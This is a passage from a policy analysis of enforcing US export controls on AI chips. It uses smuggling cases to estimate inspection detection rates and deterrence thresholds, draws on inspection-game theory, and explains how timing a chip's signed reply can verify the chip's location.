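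Sun has since pleaded guilty to three conspiracy counts and to obstructing justice, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. His sentencing is set for 8 September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Liaw's trial was due to start in November 2026, but *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that it was postponed to March 2027. No court will test most of the prosecutors' account before then.

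### The Megaspeed check

BIS had inspected another large buyer, Megaspeed, in June 2025. Its agents went with Singaporean law enforcement officials and interviewed the chief executive, Alice Huang, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). The inspection was not random, as the department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and had asked Nvidia for its sales records in May. Tom's Hardware reports that US officials had noticed that the number of chips Megaspeed imported did not match the capacity of its disclosed data centres.

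The two departments' statement did not say what the inspectors found, so the case does not show how reliably inspections detect violations. It does show how slowly public action can follow a visit. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in the month of the check, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. But BIS did not put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List until November 2026, 17 months after the check. Exports to the seven now need a licence, which BIS will normally refuse, according to *Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist*. Senator Maria Cantwell had accused the Commerce Department that month of delaying restrictions despite repeated warnings, MeriTalk reports. Investigators may have had reason to wait, for example to protect a criminal case. The departments' November statement announced no charges against Megaspeed,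 according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026).

Late that month, it was still unclear where all the chips had gone. Megaspeed had hired an American law firm to review its inventory. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* reports that Malaysian officials were trying to find out whether its subsidiary Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips. The Rakyat Post reports that financing documents linked the rack found in Shanghai to a facility associated with Alice Huang.

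Nvidia said it identified nearly all of Megaspeed's chips after visiting more warehouses, which suggests that a chip missing from one site may just be in storage. But the Super Micro defendants allegedly imitated servers stored in a warehouse, so a count of boxes is poor evidence unless someone opens and tests a few.

Even a perfect count of the chips would not have shown an inspector who was using them. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre on behalf of Alibaba. YTL, which owns the data centre, said reports that its facilities had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers were "completely untrue".

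### Raising inspection sensitivity

A label check confirms only that a label is present. If the Super Micro allegations are true, an inspector could have checked every label in the warehouse without finding a problem, so the sensitivity of the inspection would have been close to zero.

Switching the machines on would have helped expose the replicas, because they did not work. Inspectors need to test only a few machines, as long as they choose which ones themselves. If a fifth of the servers in a building are replicas, testing ten at random gives an 89% chance of including at least one. If nine-tenths are replicas, testing two gives a 99% chance. An inspector with a single day should therefore spend less of it reading labels so that there is time to test more machines.

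The test is almost no burden on the owner if the servers are already running. Boxed servers are harder to test, because staff have to unpack them and connect power and sometimes liquid cooling, which a warehouse may not have. BIS could require the owner to move a few chosen servers to a data centre and test them there under supervision. It could also ask why the owner is storing so many, since unused servers earn nothing.

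A working machine may still be the wrong one, such as an older model with a new label. To rule this out, the inspector can use attestation, in which a chip uses a key stored inside it to prove its identity cryptographically. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers for screening and attestation of a powered-on chip for confirmation. The inspector should issue the challenge from trusted equipment and cut the server off from outside networks, because otherwise the reply might come from a chip somewhere else.

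Attestation during a visit would cost owners little in lost computing time. Testing ten eight-chip servers for an hour would take 80 chip-hours, worth $240 at a rental price of $3 per chip-hour. The cost would be higher if the test interrupted a large job spread over many servers. Owners are more likely to object to an outsider connecting equipment to machines that hold customers' data. They could reduce the risk to that data by first moving customers' work off those servers, but the inspector would have to stay with the machines while they did so.

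Tamper-evident seals could save owners from repeating these tests. A seal shows visible damage if someone opens the server or removes the label, so an inspector who has tested a machine once can seal it and check only the seal next time. But owners have to open servers for repairs. At the replacement rates above, an owner of 2,000 chips would break seals between nine and 100 times a year for failed chips alone, and would have to report each repair and get a new seal. Smugglers can also forge seals, so each one needs a unique pattern that inspectors can compare with a photograph. Sealing a server that nobody has tested achieves little, since the server may already be a replica.

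Unannounced inspections leave less time to stage a site. They would be less effective against a smuggler who already has the replicas, as the defendants allegedly did by December 2025. They also require the owner to have someone available at all hours to admit and accompany inspectors, and to let in visitors whom security staff have had no time to check.

Checking credentials is the cheapest of these measures. Inspectors can compare the escorts with the names on file and telephone the firms the escorts claim to represent. The auditors need checking too, because any who work for the seller have a commercial reason to approve a large customer. BIS could choose the auditors, send them in pairs and change the pairs often. It could also refuse photographs supplied by the company. BIS, or whoever pays the auditors, would bear most of the cost.

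If an inspector arrives unannounced and uses attestation to check chips' identities, a smuggler could not pass the inspection by borrowing similar chips from another site, because the borrowed chips' keys would not match the registry. The smuggler would have to produce the exact chips the inspector asked for, in working order, before the inspector left.

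## What detection rate present inspection capacity allows

Visits that thorough take time, and BIS has about 25 officers abroad to make them. If four or five officers worked only on AI chips, they would probably catch smugglers who had emptied ten large data centres, but would probably miss a smuggler who had emptied only one.

### Checks, officers and results

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made about 1,000 end-use checks in 2021. It made 2,988 in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 combined, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026). BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* lists 1,840 checks for fiscal year 2025. Those checks took place in 73 countries, and all but 54 were post-shipment verifications.

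Export control officers, whom BIS stations at embassies and consulates, made about 88% of the 2025 checks. BIS had 11 of these officers in 2022 and 2023, and Axios (2025) reported 12 in June 2025. If 12 officers made about 1,620 checks, each made about 135, or one every two working days. Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that the agency had 25 officers abroad and that its enforcement resources were "spread too thin" (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). At 135 checks each, 25 officers could make about 3,400 checks a year.

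The annual report doesn't say how many checks concerned AI chips or how many found a problem. The most detailed results come from 676 checks in 2022 and 2023 that mainly concerned Russia and Belarus. BIS rated 38 of them (5.6%) unfavourable, meaning there were signs of diversion or another violation. It rated another 94 unverified because the officer could not complete the check, for example because the company would not cooperate or could not be found. BIS cites the combined share of almost 20% as evidence that its checks are effective. The checks do find problems, but most of the cases in that share were unverified, so the officer had not established that anything was wrong with the goods.

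The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General criticises BIS for checking less than 1% of exported items. BIS reasonably replies that most American exports are outside its jurisdiction and that many others, such as farm products, pose little risk. But BIS also rejected a recommendation to calculate how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a target would push staff to rush. A rushed visit to an AI data centre would be of little use, but without that calculation Congress cannot tell what detection rate its funding for inspections provides.

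### What became of the budget request

The administration asked for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, nearly double the $235 million enacted for 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. Kessler testified that the money would raise the number of enforcement positions from 299 to 669 and the number of officers abroad from 25 to 65. At the 2025 pace per officer, 65 officers could make about 8,800 checks a year.

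Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by late November 2026. A summary of the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $414.2 million for BIS. But the Senate had passed none of the year's twelve spending bills and the House only three, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). A stopgap law was keeping agencies at roughly their 2026 budgets until 11 December, and Steptoe's law firm newsletter, *The Topline* (2026), described the negotiations as stalled.

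The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2025 that BIS had no long-term workforce plan, although its funded positions had grown from 403 to 585 since 2013.

### What random visits would detect

To turn these staff numbers into detection rates, suppose that 10 million exported AI chips sit in 1,000 foreign sites, with 10,000 chips in each. Baker's estimated range for the number of large data centres worldwide has an upper end of 1,000, though smugglers may also use warehouses and smaller rooms. Assume also that BIS has a complete registry, picks sites at random and visits none of them twice in a year. At each site, the inspector checks 50 chips by serial number and always notices if one of them is missing or substituted. Chips that go missing stay missing, so the date of the visit doesn't matter.

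Testing chips takes longer than an ordinary check, so suppose an officer can make 45 of these visits a year instead of 135. Fifty visits would then take about one officer, and 200 would take four or five of the current 25 officers. BIS would need 20 officers for 900 visits, half of the 40 the administration wants to add.

| Visits a year | One site emptied (10,000 chips) | Ten sites emptied (100,000 chips) | 100 sites missing 100 chips each (10,000 chips) |
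|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 40% | 87% |
| 200 | 20% | 89% | over 99% |
| 900 | 90% | over 99% | over 99% |

The chance of finding a single emptied site is the share of sites that inspectors visit. With 200 visits, it would be 40% if there were 500 sites and 10% if there were 2,000. If the owner has an even chance of staging a convincing set of replicas, the chance of detection halves, for example from 20% to 10%.

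The last column of the table makes small losses look easier to detect than they are. In 50 visits, inspectors would check for 2,500 chips and find, on average, only two or three missing because of diversion. With 0.5% of registry entries out of date, as in the earlier example, another 12 or 13 would be missing for innocent reasons, so the diversion would be much harder to recognize than if inspectors found an empty building.

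### Random visits and targeted visits

BIS chooses its checks by risk. Its specialists search millions of shipping records, largely by hand, for suspicious buyers and shipments. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General interviewed the eight specialists who selected the Russia and Belarus checks. One looked at shipments up to a year old, and another went back five years. None made a risk assessment, and most either did not know the agency's main targeting guidelines or did not use them. BIS may therefore be choosing sites little better than chance would, and it has no randomly selected visits to compare its choices with.

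Better targeting could help a great deal. Suppose BIS can make 200 visits a year and marks 200 of the 1,000 sites as high-risk. A smuggler has emptied one site. That site has an 80% chance of being marked high-risk if the risk signals are good, but is not marked if the smuggler has learnt the signals. The next table gives the chance of finding the emptied site in each case, with BIS drawing its random visits from all 1,000 sites.

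| Split of 200 visits | Signals are good | Smuggler avoids the signals |
|---|---|---|
| All random | 20% | 20% |
| 100 targeted, 100 random | 46% | 10% |
| 150 targeted, 50 random | 62% | 5% |
| All targeted | 80% | 0% |

Smugglers can learn the warning signs and hide them. In the Super Micro case, false leases allegedly hid a lack of data-centre space. Another obvious sign is a new company with no history, but a patient smuggler can buy an older company instead.

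Making a quarter of the visits random seems a reasonable start. BIS would keep most of the benefit of targeting, and no owner could be sure of escaping a visit. If inspectors found violations as often on random visits as on targeted ones, BIS would also know that its targeting signals were worthless and needed replacing.

Only the random visits can measure how common diversion is, because the 20% failure rate among suspicious buyers is almost no guide to the rate among other buyers. But 50 random visits give only a rough estimate when the losses are concentrated at a few sites. Even if inspectors found all 50 sites intact, the 95% confidence limit would allow for nearly 6% of all sites being empty, which would mean almost 600,000 missing chips. After four years of the same results, the limit would fall to about 1.5%, provided the diversion rate had stayed constant.

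### How known diversions came to light

None of the best-known cases began with a random inspection, and several came to light through records kept for other purposes. Import records made US officials suspicious of Megaspeed, and Juniewicz found signs of smuggling in Malaysian and Chinese trade figures.

Bloomberg reporters found the Blackwell rack in Shanghai in November 2026 through a loan. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had offered the rack as collateral for 96 million yuan, and the lender's filings included the rack's serial number, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. The reporters entered the number into a public warranty database, which showed that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had made the rack and gave a model name matching a GB300 NVL72.

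Gigabyte would not say who had bought the rack. The Rakyat Post has reported that the customer was in Malaysia, but it is still unclear who moved the rack to China. With a chip registry, a BIS official could have looked up the last declared owner within minutes and asked that owner to produce the rack. A registry would therefore be useful even for chips that inspectors never sample.

A second company at the same site, Shanghai Kezhan, disclosed 32 servers with H200 chips but gave no serial numbers, which makes the servers harder to trace. According to customs data, the company received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia in May 2025. The customs form described the goods as "storage chassis", but the product code was for computing servers, and the price of about $264,000 per unit was far too high for storage equipment.

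Checking clues like these costs little, and BIS could use them to decide which sites to visit. But smugglers do not always leave them. The loan filings covered only hardware the companies had used as collateral, so a company that paid in cash would not appear. The known cases also do not show whether random inspections would work, because BIS has not been making any. They do suggest that an agency with few inspectors should have someone reading customs records and loan filings.

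### More officers, private auditors and exporters

More visits by BIS would be fairly cheap. According to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, the agency has requested $151.9 million for 290 agents and about 40 more officers abroad, or roughly $460,000 per person. If an officer makes 45 visits a year, each visit costs about $10,000 and 900 visits cost $9 million. Officers abroad probably cost more than the average, but even at twice the price, 900 visits would take about 4% of the agency's requested budget. Finding the officers' time would be harder, because they also have to check every other kind of controlled export, including goods that might end up in Russia.

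Private auditors could do much of the inspection of AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit independent firms, because they doubt the agency will ever have enough staff to check the volume of controlled goods. At 45 visits a year each, about 22 auditors could visit all 1,000 sites annually, or about 44 if they worked in pairs. Honest, competent auditors would find any site that stayed empty for a year.

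The auditors' honesty would depend partly on who hired them, as pollution regulators have found. BIS could assign them itself and pay them from a fee on every export licence. It could also have its own officers check their work. If the auditors had wrongly approved ten emptied sites among the 1,000, two or three officers revisiting 100 sites at random would have a 65% chance of reaching at least one of the ten. That would be a serious risk for an auditing firm that could lose its accreditation over a single false report.

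Chip companies and server builders can also check their own customers, either voluntarily or because BIS makes it a condition of export. They know which serial numbers they sold to whom and can recognise their own products. Such checks can reveal a large gap, as Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed did. But a seller may lose any customer it reports, and the accused in the Super Micro case include the company's co-founder. Exporters' checks would therefore be a useful addition to independent checks but a poor replacement for them.

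Avellar and Grunewald also describe a cheaper check that involves no visit. An exporter, auditor or BIS official picks a random sample of chips and follows each one through the paperwork, from the sales contract and bill of lading to the warehouse's receiving records. Language models could do much of the reading. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness "low" because smugglers can forge documents, and they consider it practical mainly for a company's direct sales. It would catch careless smugglers and leave inspectors more time for the careful ones.

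### Inspections by host states

Unlike BIS, Malaysia and Singapore have the legal power to enter buildings in their territory. If 100 of the 1,000 sites were in Malaysia, two or three local inspectors could visit all 100 once a year.

However, the host government may not want to find many violations, because data centres bring it investment and the export rules being broken are American. The United States could offer faster licences to countries that inspect well, and ask to join a random tenth of the visits to check the quality of inspections. This arrangement would be much weaker under an AI treaty, since the host state might itself be the violator.

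BIS specialists notify the foreign government, the company or both before a check. Local inspectors could give less notice if their government let them choose sites on the day of the inspection, although word of a visit could still leak.

### Following up what inspectors find

Extra visits achieve little if nobody acts on the results. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that BIS had opened no investigative lead for seven of the 38 unfavourable checks. BIS was also supposed to add the companies from the 94 unverified checks to a watch list it uses to screen licence applications, but it never added 15 of them and took 706 days to add another. BIS said the workload from new sanctions against Russia and Belarus was to blame.

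One company did not respond to the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to be receiving the goods. The officer recommended putting it on the Unverified List, a public list that warns exporters about such buyers. Nobody nominated it, which supervisors attributed to staff turnover.

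## How often inspectors must come, and what deters a violator

How often inspectors must visit to catch a violation depends on how long it stays visible. A visit every few years may be enough to discover that chips are permanently missing, but it will nearly always miss a three-month training run. Whether visits deter a violator also depends on what the violator stands to gain and lose.

### The chance of arriving in time

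Suppose inspectors visit a site r times a year on average, and a visit is equally likely on every day, whatever happened on the days before. A violation at the site is visible for T years. If T is cut into n short intervals, the chance that no visit falls in a given interval is about 1 − rT/n, and the chance that none falls in any of them is that number multiplied by itself n times. As the intervals shrink, the product approaches e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one visit while the violation is visible is therefore:

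P = 1 − e^(−rT)

With one visit a year on average, inspectors catch a 90-day violation about 22% of the time. The figure would be 25% with exactly one visit every year, but here some years have two visits and others have none. Inspectors detect a chip that stays missing for two years about 86% of the time. If they notice only a fraction s of the violations in front of them, and their mistakes are independent, the effective visit rate falls from r to s × r.

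| Average time between visits | 7-day run | 30-day run | 90-day run | Chips missing for two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 0.4% | 2% | 5% | 33% |
| One year | 2% | 8% | 22% | 86% |
| Three months | 7% | 28% | 63% | over 99% |
| One month | 21% | 63% | 95% | over 99% |

The five-year row corresponds to 200 visits a year across 1,000 sites, which four or five officers could manage. Each site needs a little over one visit a year for a 90% chance of catching chips that are missing for two years, and more than nine for the same chance of catching a 90-day run.

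An operator can also shorten a run by using more chips. Ten times as many chips could in principle finish a 90-day run in nine days, and if they are all in one building, a yearly visit has only a 2% chance of catching it. Spreading the chips over ten sites would not give the operator the same advantage, because the ten sites together would receive ten times as many visits.

### How long detection takes

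If inspectors visit at random times, r times a year on average, a violation that never ends goes an average of 1/r years before a visit. With one visit a year, the average delay is one year, but inspectors find half of all violations within about eight months, while 14% go undetected for more than two years. With one visit every five years, the average delay before detection is five years, or ten if each visit has only a 50% chance of detecting the violation.

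A visit is useless unless it comes before a forbidden training run ends. When a random yearly visit catches a 90-day run, it does so on day 43 on average. By then nearly half the work is done, and the operator may already have copied an intermediate version of the model.

Punishment takes even longer. Greg Lui, who owns a computer company in California, allegedly smuggled servers worth more than $300 million to China in 2023 and 2024. According to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, he first appeared in court on 1 October 2026. Investigators may have known about the shipments for much of that time, but other smugglers had no public sign of it.

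### When a violator is deterred

Inspectors do not have to catch every violator if the risk of being caught puts most of them off. The economist Gary Becker treated crime this way in an essay first published in 1968 and reprinted as Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*. Suppose a violator gains G if nobody notices and loses L if caught, both measured against having obeyed the rules. If p is the chance of being caught and punished, the violator expects to gain (1 − p)G − pL. This is negative, and a violator who cares only about the average outcome is deterred, when:

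p > G/(G + L)

If G and L are equal, p has to exceed 50%. If L is nine times G, 10% is enough.

NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that, in one purchase, Lui allegedly bought 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million. The resale price is not public, so this example assumes that a smuggler sells such a batch for 50% more than it cost, which makes G $3.8 million. PC Gamer's *The US gov shut down a $160 million smuggling operation* gives possible penalties from another case, in which one defendant faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, and two others face up to ten years each. The table assumes that the smuggler would pay $1 million to avoid each year in prison.

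| What being caught costs the smuggler | L | p needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| The profit and a $1 million fine | $1 million | 79% |
| The profit, the fine and the $7.6 million paid for the servers | $8.6 million | 31% |
| All of that and ten years in prison | $18.6 million | 17% |

The markup matters about as much as the prison sentence. A markup of 100% raises the 31% in the middle row to 47%, and a markup of 20% lowers it to 15%.

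A visit every five years has a 33% chance of finding chips that are missing for two years. That is barely above the middle threshold, and it falls to 18% if inspectors notice only half of all missing chips. Some discoveries also go unpunished. If half do, the chance of discovery has to be 62% to deter the same smuggler. Customs records and informants can also expose a smuggler, which raises p.

Losing the goods makes the biggest difference in this example, but a violator is far from certain to lose them. In the $160 million case, the government seized just over $50 million in chips and cash. Once a buyer in China has the servers and has paid the smuggler, investigators have to find the money.

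Making smugglers lose what they spent on the servers, as well as their profit, matters even more in large schemes, because a prison term does not grow with the number of servers. Suppose a smuggler buys $300 million of servers and marks them up by 50%. If the smuggler would lose only the profit, pay a $1 million fine and serve ten years in prison, valued as before, p has to exceed 93% to deter them. If they would also lose the $300 million, about 32% is enough. Fines that rise with the value of the goods would therefore deter the largest smugglers more than longer sentences would, provided the government can collect the fines.

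Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, summarises Becker's wider conclusion that society's total loss is lowest at some level of crime above zero, because fighting crime is itself costly. Governments can aim for that level by choosing the penalty and the chance of conviction together. This is a reasonable way to think about diverted servers, since a few of them do limited damage, but it is much less suited to a violation that must not happen even once.

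### Violators whom penalties do not reach

Becker's condition assumes that the person who decides to break the rules is the one punished. A shell company has few assets and no reputation to lose. Maruccia reports in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that one group of alleged smugglers bought chips through a front company called Janford Realtor. Blacklisting such a company costs its owners only the fee for registering another.

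A shell company can also disappear before anyone visits. The chips it bought are still missing, but for the purpose of punishing someone, T lasts only until the company can no longer be traced. If inspectors come every five years on average, the chance that they visit before the company dissolves is about 10% if it lasts six months and 33% if it lasts two years. The people behind it can still be punished if they live within reach of the law. When Maruccia wrote about the Janford case, police had arrested one of the four people charged.

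Others are out of reach, like the Super Micro defendant who is still a fugitive. For someone who can stay in a country that will not extradite them, L may be little more than lost business and restricted travel.

A state is harder still to deter. Lui's customers allegedly included the Chinese government. A government gains computing power that it may consider vital, rather than a resale margin. An American court cannot imprison it, and if caught it mostly risks more sanctions or the collapse of an agreement it was already breaking. If it values the chips at nine times the harm from exposure, p has to exceed 90% to deter it.

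Inspections can still raise the price such a buyer pays, because its suppliers are people who can go to prison. In the middle row of the table above, a smuggler who faces a 31% chance of being caught needs a markup of about 50% to break even. At a 50% chance, the same smuggler needs a markup of 113%. Some buyers would give up at that price, but a government with a strategic reason to want the chips might well pay it.

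### Why the inspector has to randomise

So far we have assumed that a visit is equally likely on any day and that the violator does not react to it, but real violators watch the inspector. Mathematicians study this behavior with inspection games. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines these as models of an inspector who checks whether another party is keeping a legal obligation that it may want to break. The field began with arms control in the 1960s and has since spread to auditing and environmental surveillance, according to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002).

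The smallest useful example comes from a game that Melvin Dresher published in 1962 and that *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) generalises. The inspector has one visit to use, in either the first or the second half of the year. The operator can break the rules once, and sees whether the visit has taken place. The operator gains 1 by breaking the rules in a half without a visit, loses 1 by breaking them in the half with the visit, and gets 0 by obeying all year. The inspector loses whatever the operator gains, and vice versa.

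Any fixed plan fails, because if the inspector always comes in the same half, the operator breaks the rules in the other half and earns 1.

Tossing a coin to choose between an early and a late visit is better, but it isn't the best strategy. An operator who breaks the rules at once has an even chance of being caught and gains nothing on average. An operator who waits gains 1/2 on average, because half the time the visit comes early and the operator can then break the rules safely. If there is no early visit, the operator obeys the rules.

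The inspector should therefore come early less often. Let x be the chance of an early visit. The operator's average gain is (1 − x) − x, or 1 − 2x, from breaking the rules at once and x from waiting. Both equal 1/3 when x is 1/3. The operator can gain more than that by waiting if x is higher, or by breaking the rules at once if x is lower. So the inspector does best to come in the first half of the year one time in three and otherwise save the visit to protect the second half.

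With these payoffs, the operator is still better off cheating than obeying, because one visit is too few or the penalty is too small. Von Stengel also considers games in which a detected violation hurts both sides. In these games, an inspector who can commit to the random schedule in advance does better than one who cannot, because the operator then obeys as long as any visits remain.

An agency should therefore keep owners from working out that no more visits are coming. A fixed quota of one visit per site per year fails because an owner visited in February can break the rules for the rest of the year without risking another visit. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) proposes making the gaps between visits follow an exponential distribution. It calls such a plan "memoryless" because a site's chance of a visit stays the same however many it has already had. The formula at the start of this section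 assumes the same kind of plan.

### Random visits and fixed schedules

Randomising helps much less when evidence lasts. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) solves a game based on stores of spent nuclear fuel, in which inspectors make one visit at the end of the first, second or third quarter and a full count at the end of the year. An operator who breaks the rules wants to stay undetected as long as possible. The inspectors' best plan is to choose the three dates with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. An operator who starts at the best time is then detected after an average of 11/6 quarters, or five and a half months.

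If the inspectors always came in the middle of the year, the operator could stay undetected for six months. Randomising therefore gains about two weeks. It would help far more against a 90-day training run that leaves no trace, because an operator who knew the inspection date could avoid it every time.

Avenhaus and Krieger also give a deterrence condition for violations that earn more the longer they last. In the three-date game, the operator obeys if the penalty is more than 11/6 times what the violation earns in a quarter. If diverted chips earned a cloud company $1 million a quarter, a guaranteed penalty above about $1.8 million would deter it. This assumes the year-end count catches every violation.

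They also compare thorough visits with frequent ones. To find one broken seal among 100 within six months on average, inspectors could check 84 seals on one visit, 50 on each of two, or 46 on each of three. The single visit takes the fewest checks in total, although the inspector may need a second day to check 84 seals. An agency looking for missing chips might likewise do better with a few careful visits than with many quick ones.

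Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, examine when a regulator should inspect at random times or at fixed intervals. In their model, a firm's effort affects the quality of its product, which changes slowly and is revealed to the public by an inspection. The regulator wants the firm to make an effort at all times, and may also want to know the quality for its own sake.

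If the regulator mainly wants to keep the firm making an effort, the cheapest policy is random visits at a constant rate. With fixed dates, the firm has least reason to try just after a visit, so the regulator has to set the dates close enough together to motivate it even then, and spends more than necessary on the rest of the interval. If the regulator mainly wants information, fixed dates are better, because a random visit may come so soon after the last one that it reveals little new. If both matter, the regulator should leave a firm alone for a set period after each visit, then inspect some firms as soon as the period ends and the rest at random.

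That quiet period does little harm in the model because quality changes slowly and the next visit is likely to reveal a lapse. It would be dangerous with data centres, because an operator who knew that no inspector would come for three months could complete a 90-day run. The firms in the model also care about their reputation, unlike smugglers with a shell company. Varas and colleagues expect fixed dates to become more attractive where cheating is less tempting, for instance because there are direct financial penalties.

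Deterrence also depends on whether the violator expects to be around for the next visit. A founder who spends an investor's money on himself delays the project, so he will still be there on the review date, and a fixed date is a real threat. A bank that neglects its risks may fail before the review, so a distant date means little to its managers, and a visit that could come tomorrow means more. A smuggler who plans to close the company within months is in a similar position to the bank's managers.

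An agency could combine the two methods by counting every chip on a known date each year and making random visits in between. The count would find lasting losses and correct the registry. The random visits would keep violators at risk of being caught for the rest of the year, but only if the timing is unpredictable. American nursing homes get unannounced inspections at fairly regular intervals, and Gandhi, Olenski and Shi found in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* that the homes slacken after an inspection and work harder as the next one approaches.

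### Advance notice

Telling the owner about a visit in advance can undo the benefit of choosing its date at random. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on outside assessors working inside AI companies, warns that a predictable schedule gives a developer time to curate documents or influence its staff. It notes that unannounced inspections are standard in nuclear safeguards, food and drug manufacturing, and British food hygiene.

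Advance notice weakens inspections more when the operator can hide a violation quickly. An operator can stop a training run, save its progress on a drive elsewhere and start a permitted job on the same chips, probably within hours. With a day's notice, the chance of catching the run is close to zero however often inspectors come. If they visit four times a year and each visit interrupts the run for three days, the operator loses 12 days of training a year.

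Missing chips are harder to hide at short notice, because the owner has to bring them back, borrow others or have replicas ready, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did.

### Harm that detection cannot undo

Finding that a server is missing can limit the damage, even though it does not bring the server back. The government can stop the next shipment, and a server in China still needs spare parts and software. The harm also builds up over years of use, so finding out after one year is better than after three.

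Most of the harm from a forbidden model may come after the training run ends, when no inspection can establish that every copy is gone. An inspection after that point can still lead to punishment, which may deter other developers, but it cannot prevent what the violator does with the model.

To prevent a forbidden run, inspectors have to arrive well before it ends. For a 90% chance of reaching a site within the first 30 days of a run, they would have to visit each site 28 times a year, or about once every 13 days. If each officer made 45 visits a year, covering 1,000 sites would take more than 600 officers, and BIS has 25 abroad. If only 50 sites were large enough for the forbidden run, 31 officers could do it, but the owners would have to host inspectors about every other week, and the inspectors would still have to recognise the run when they saw it.

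Logs that the operator cannot alter could ease this problem by letting inspectors detect a run after it has ended. If the chips kept such logs for two years, random visits averaging one a year would have about an 86% chance of catching a 90-day run, instead of 22%. In most of those cases, the inspectors would still arrive after the model was finished.

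## Continuous checks of where chips are

An automatic system can check a chip's location every day, so it could detect a missing chip within weeks, while an agency with few inspectors might take years. The most promising system measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. It covers only chips that are running and connected to a network, and a smuggler who steals a chip's secret key can fool it. An agency would therefore still need inspectors, but they would have a much better idea of where to go.

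### Timing a chip's reply

Engineers call this method delay-based location verification, and they call the trusted servers, which stand at known places, landmarks. Each chip stores a secret key, and the verifier holds a matching public key, which can confirm the chip's signature but cannot forge it. A check has five steps:

1. The server sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody could have predicted, and starts a clock.
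2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
5. It repeats the exchange several times and keeps the fastest reply, because congestion can slow a signal down but nothing can make it travel faster than light.

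The signature is a form of attestation, and because the number is random, the owner cannot record replies in advance.

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond (ms). If a reply arrives 1 ms after the server sends the challenge, the chip is at most 150 km away, because the signal had to travel both ways. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, which would lower the limit to 100 km. A cautious verifier would still use 150 km, because a smuggler could send the signal by radio, which is nearly as fast as light in a vacuum. The chip also needs time to sign. If signing takes 2 ms and the server doesn't allow for it, the limit grows by 300 km.

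A fast reply proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one proves little, because it could come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a busy network. The verifier therefore needs servers close to where chips are supposed to be. If several servers get fast replies, the chip must be within range of all of them.

How close the servers have to be depends on the local geography. A chip in a data centre in Johor, across the strait from Singapore, should easily be able to get a reply to a Singapore server within 13 ms. A reply that fast cannot have come from Hainan, the nearest part of China with a large city, which is about 2,000 km from Singapore. Checking a chip's location is much harder in Hanoi, which is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. Even a server in the same city would have to receive the reply within 0.9 ms, including the time for signing, to rule out China.

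*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, says that finding a chip that could be anywhere in the world is difficult and would require a large, well-placed network of servers. Showing that a chip is not in a restricted country is easier, and IAPS thinks this narrower feature is probably worth adding as soon as possible.

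### Prototypes and accuracy

Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version already works on Nvidia's H100. They also report that Nvidia is developing a version that measures delays to the company's servers and will appear first on its Blackwell chips.

IAPS estimates that delay-based methods are accurate to within 10 km to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and other conditions. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to show that a chip is still in the building its owner declared, so a company could move chips to another customer across town without changing the result much.

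Satellite positioning is far more precise, at 3 to 100 metres, but IAPS notes that faking the signals costs about $200. The signals also may not reach the inside of a data centre. Locating a chip from nearby mobile-phone masts or wifi routers is accurate to between 50 and 500 metres, but it relies on insecure public infrastructure and usually requires an extra antenna on the chip. For catching smugglers, how hard a location is to fake matters more than how exact it is.

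### Ways to fool the servers

A smuggler might leave an ordinary computer in Johor, Malaysia, to receive the challenges and relay them to the chip in Shanghai. This would not work against a strict time limit, because Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Johor and the relay would add at least 25 ms to the reply, even at the speed of light.

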